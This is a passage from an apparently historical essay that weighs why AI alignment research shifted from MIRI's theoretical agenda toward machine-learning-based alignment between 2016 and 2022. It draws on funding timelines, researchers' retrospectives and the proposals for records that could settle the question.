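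### Which explanation fits which period

The case that the turn was a reaction to the theorists is strongest for 2016 to 2018. The field was still so small that a few decisions could change its direction, and one funder was becoming its largest source of money. Four people with a competing agenda advised that funder, and both they and Dewey wrote down why they doubted MIRI's approach.

People also had reasons to refuse MIRI funding that had nothing to do with theory. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, Wei Dai argued that MIRI had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for an attempt. Dai relied on a plan from about 2013 and on something Jessica Taylor said later, and others disputed the claim. Ngo replied that the plan at least failed gracefully, because MIRI first had to solve agent foundations. A funder who shared Dai's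 worry might have refused MIRI money while agreeing that alignment needed a theory.

Ngo puts more weight on institutions. *What just happened?* dates the start of a partial "paradigm shift" to around when OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in the field, before Christiano's essay. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) quotes Ngo's complaint that the field gave up clarity about AGI for "conformity to the ML ontology", meaning the concepts of mainstream machine learning. If Ngo is right, the appeal of mainstream machine learning's approval influenced researchers at least as much as their reaction against MIRI.

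The years from 2019 to 2022 are the hardest to judge. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI in April 2020 and began funding Redwood's experiments in 2021. In between, OpenAI released GPT-3 and MIRI announced that its private research had largely failed. The timing of the grants is consistent with a response to deep learning's success, the theorists' failure, or both.

Reaction to the theorists explains little of prosaic alignment's growth after 2022, since most of the new researchers had no visible connection to the dispute. It may still explain some of the existing work they found when they joined the field. Christiano, Amodei and a few others had learning from human feedback ready when language models became good enough for it to work. Their early choices could therefore shape what later researchers did, even if those choices weren't why they joined.

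Statements people made when they changed direction would help separate the explanations. Hubinger's reasons for leaving MIRI for Anthropic, for example, point more to the success of deep learning than to a change of mind about theory. Such statements are rare, and public ones may understate disagreement with MIRI. Shimi received private messages from people who shared his annoyance. After Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin" in 2022, another researcher admitted to having privately written a list of objections, and Yudkowsky asked whether people had been afraid to disagree before Christiano did.

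Open Philanthropy's internal discussions from 2020 and 2021 could show whether it funded Redwood because of GPT-3 or because it had lost confidence in MIRI. A historian could also compare young researchers who knew MIRI's arguments well in 2016 with similar researchers who had never encountered those arguments. If both groups moved into machine-learning safety at about the same rate and at the same time, the theorists had little to do with the move. If those who knew the arguments moved years earlier, and said why, the case that they were reacting to the theorists would be much stronger.
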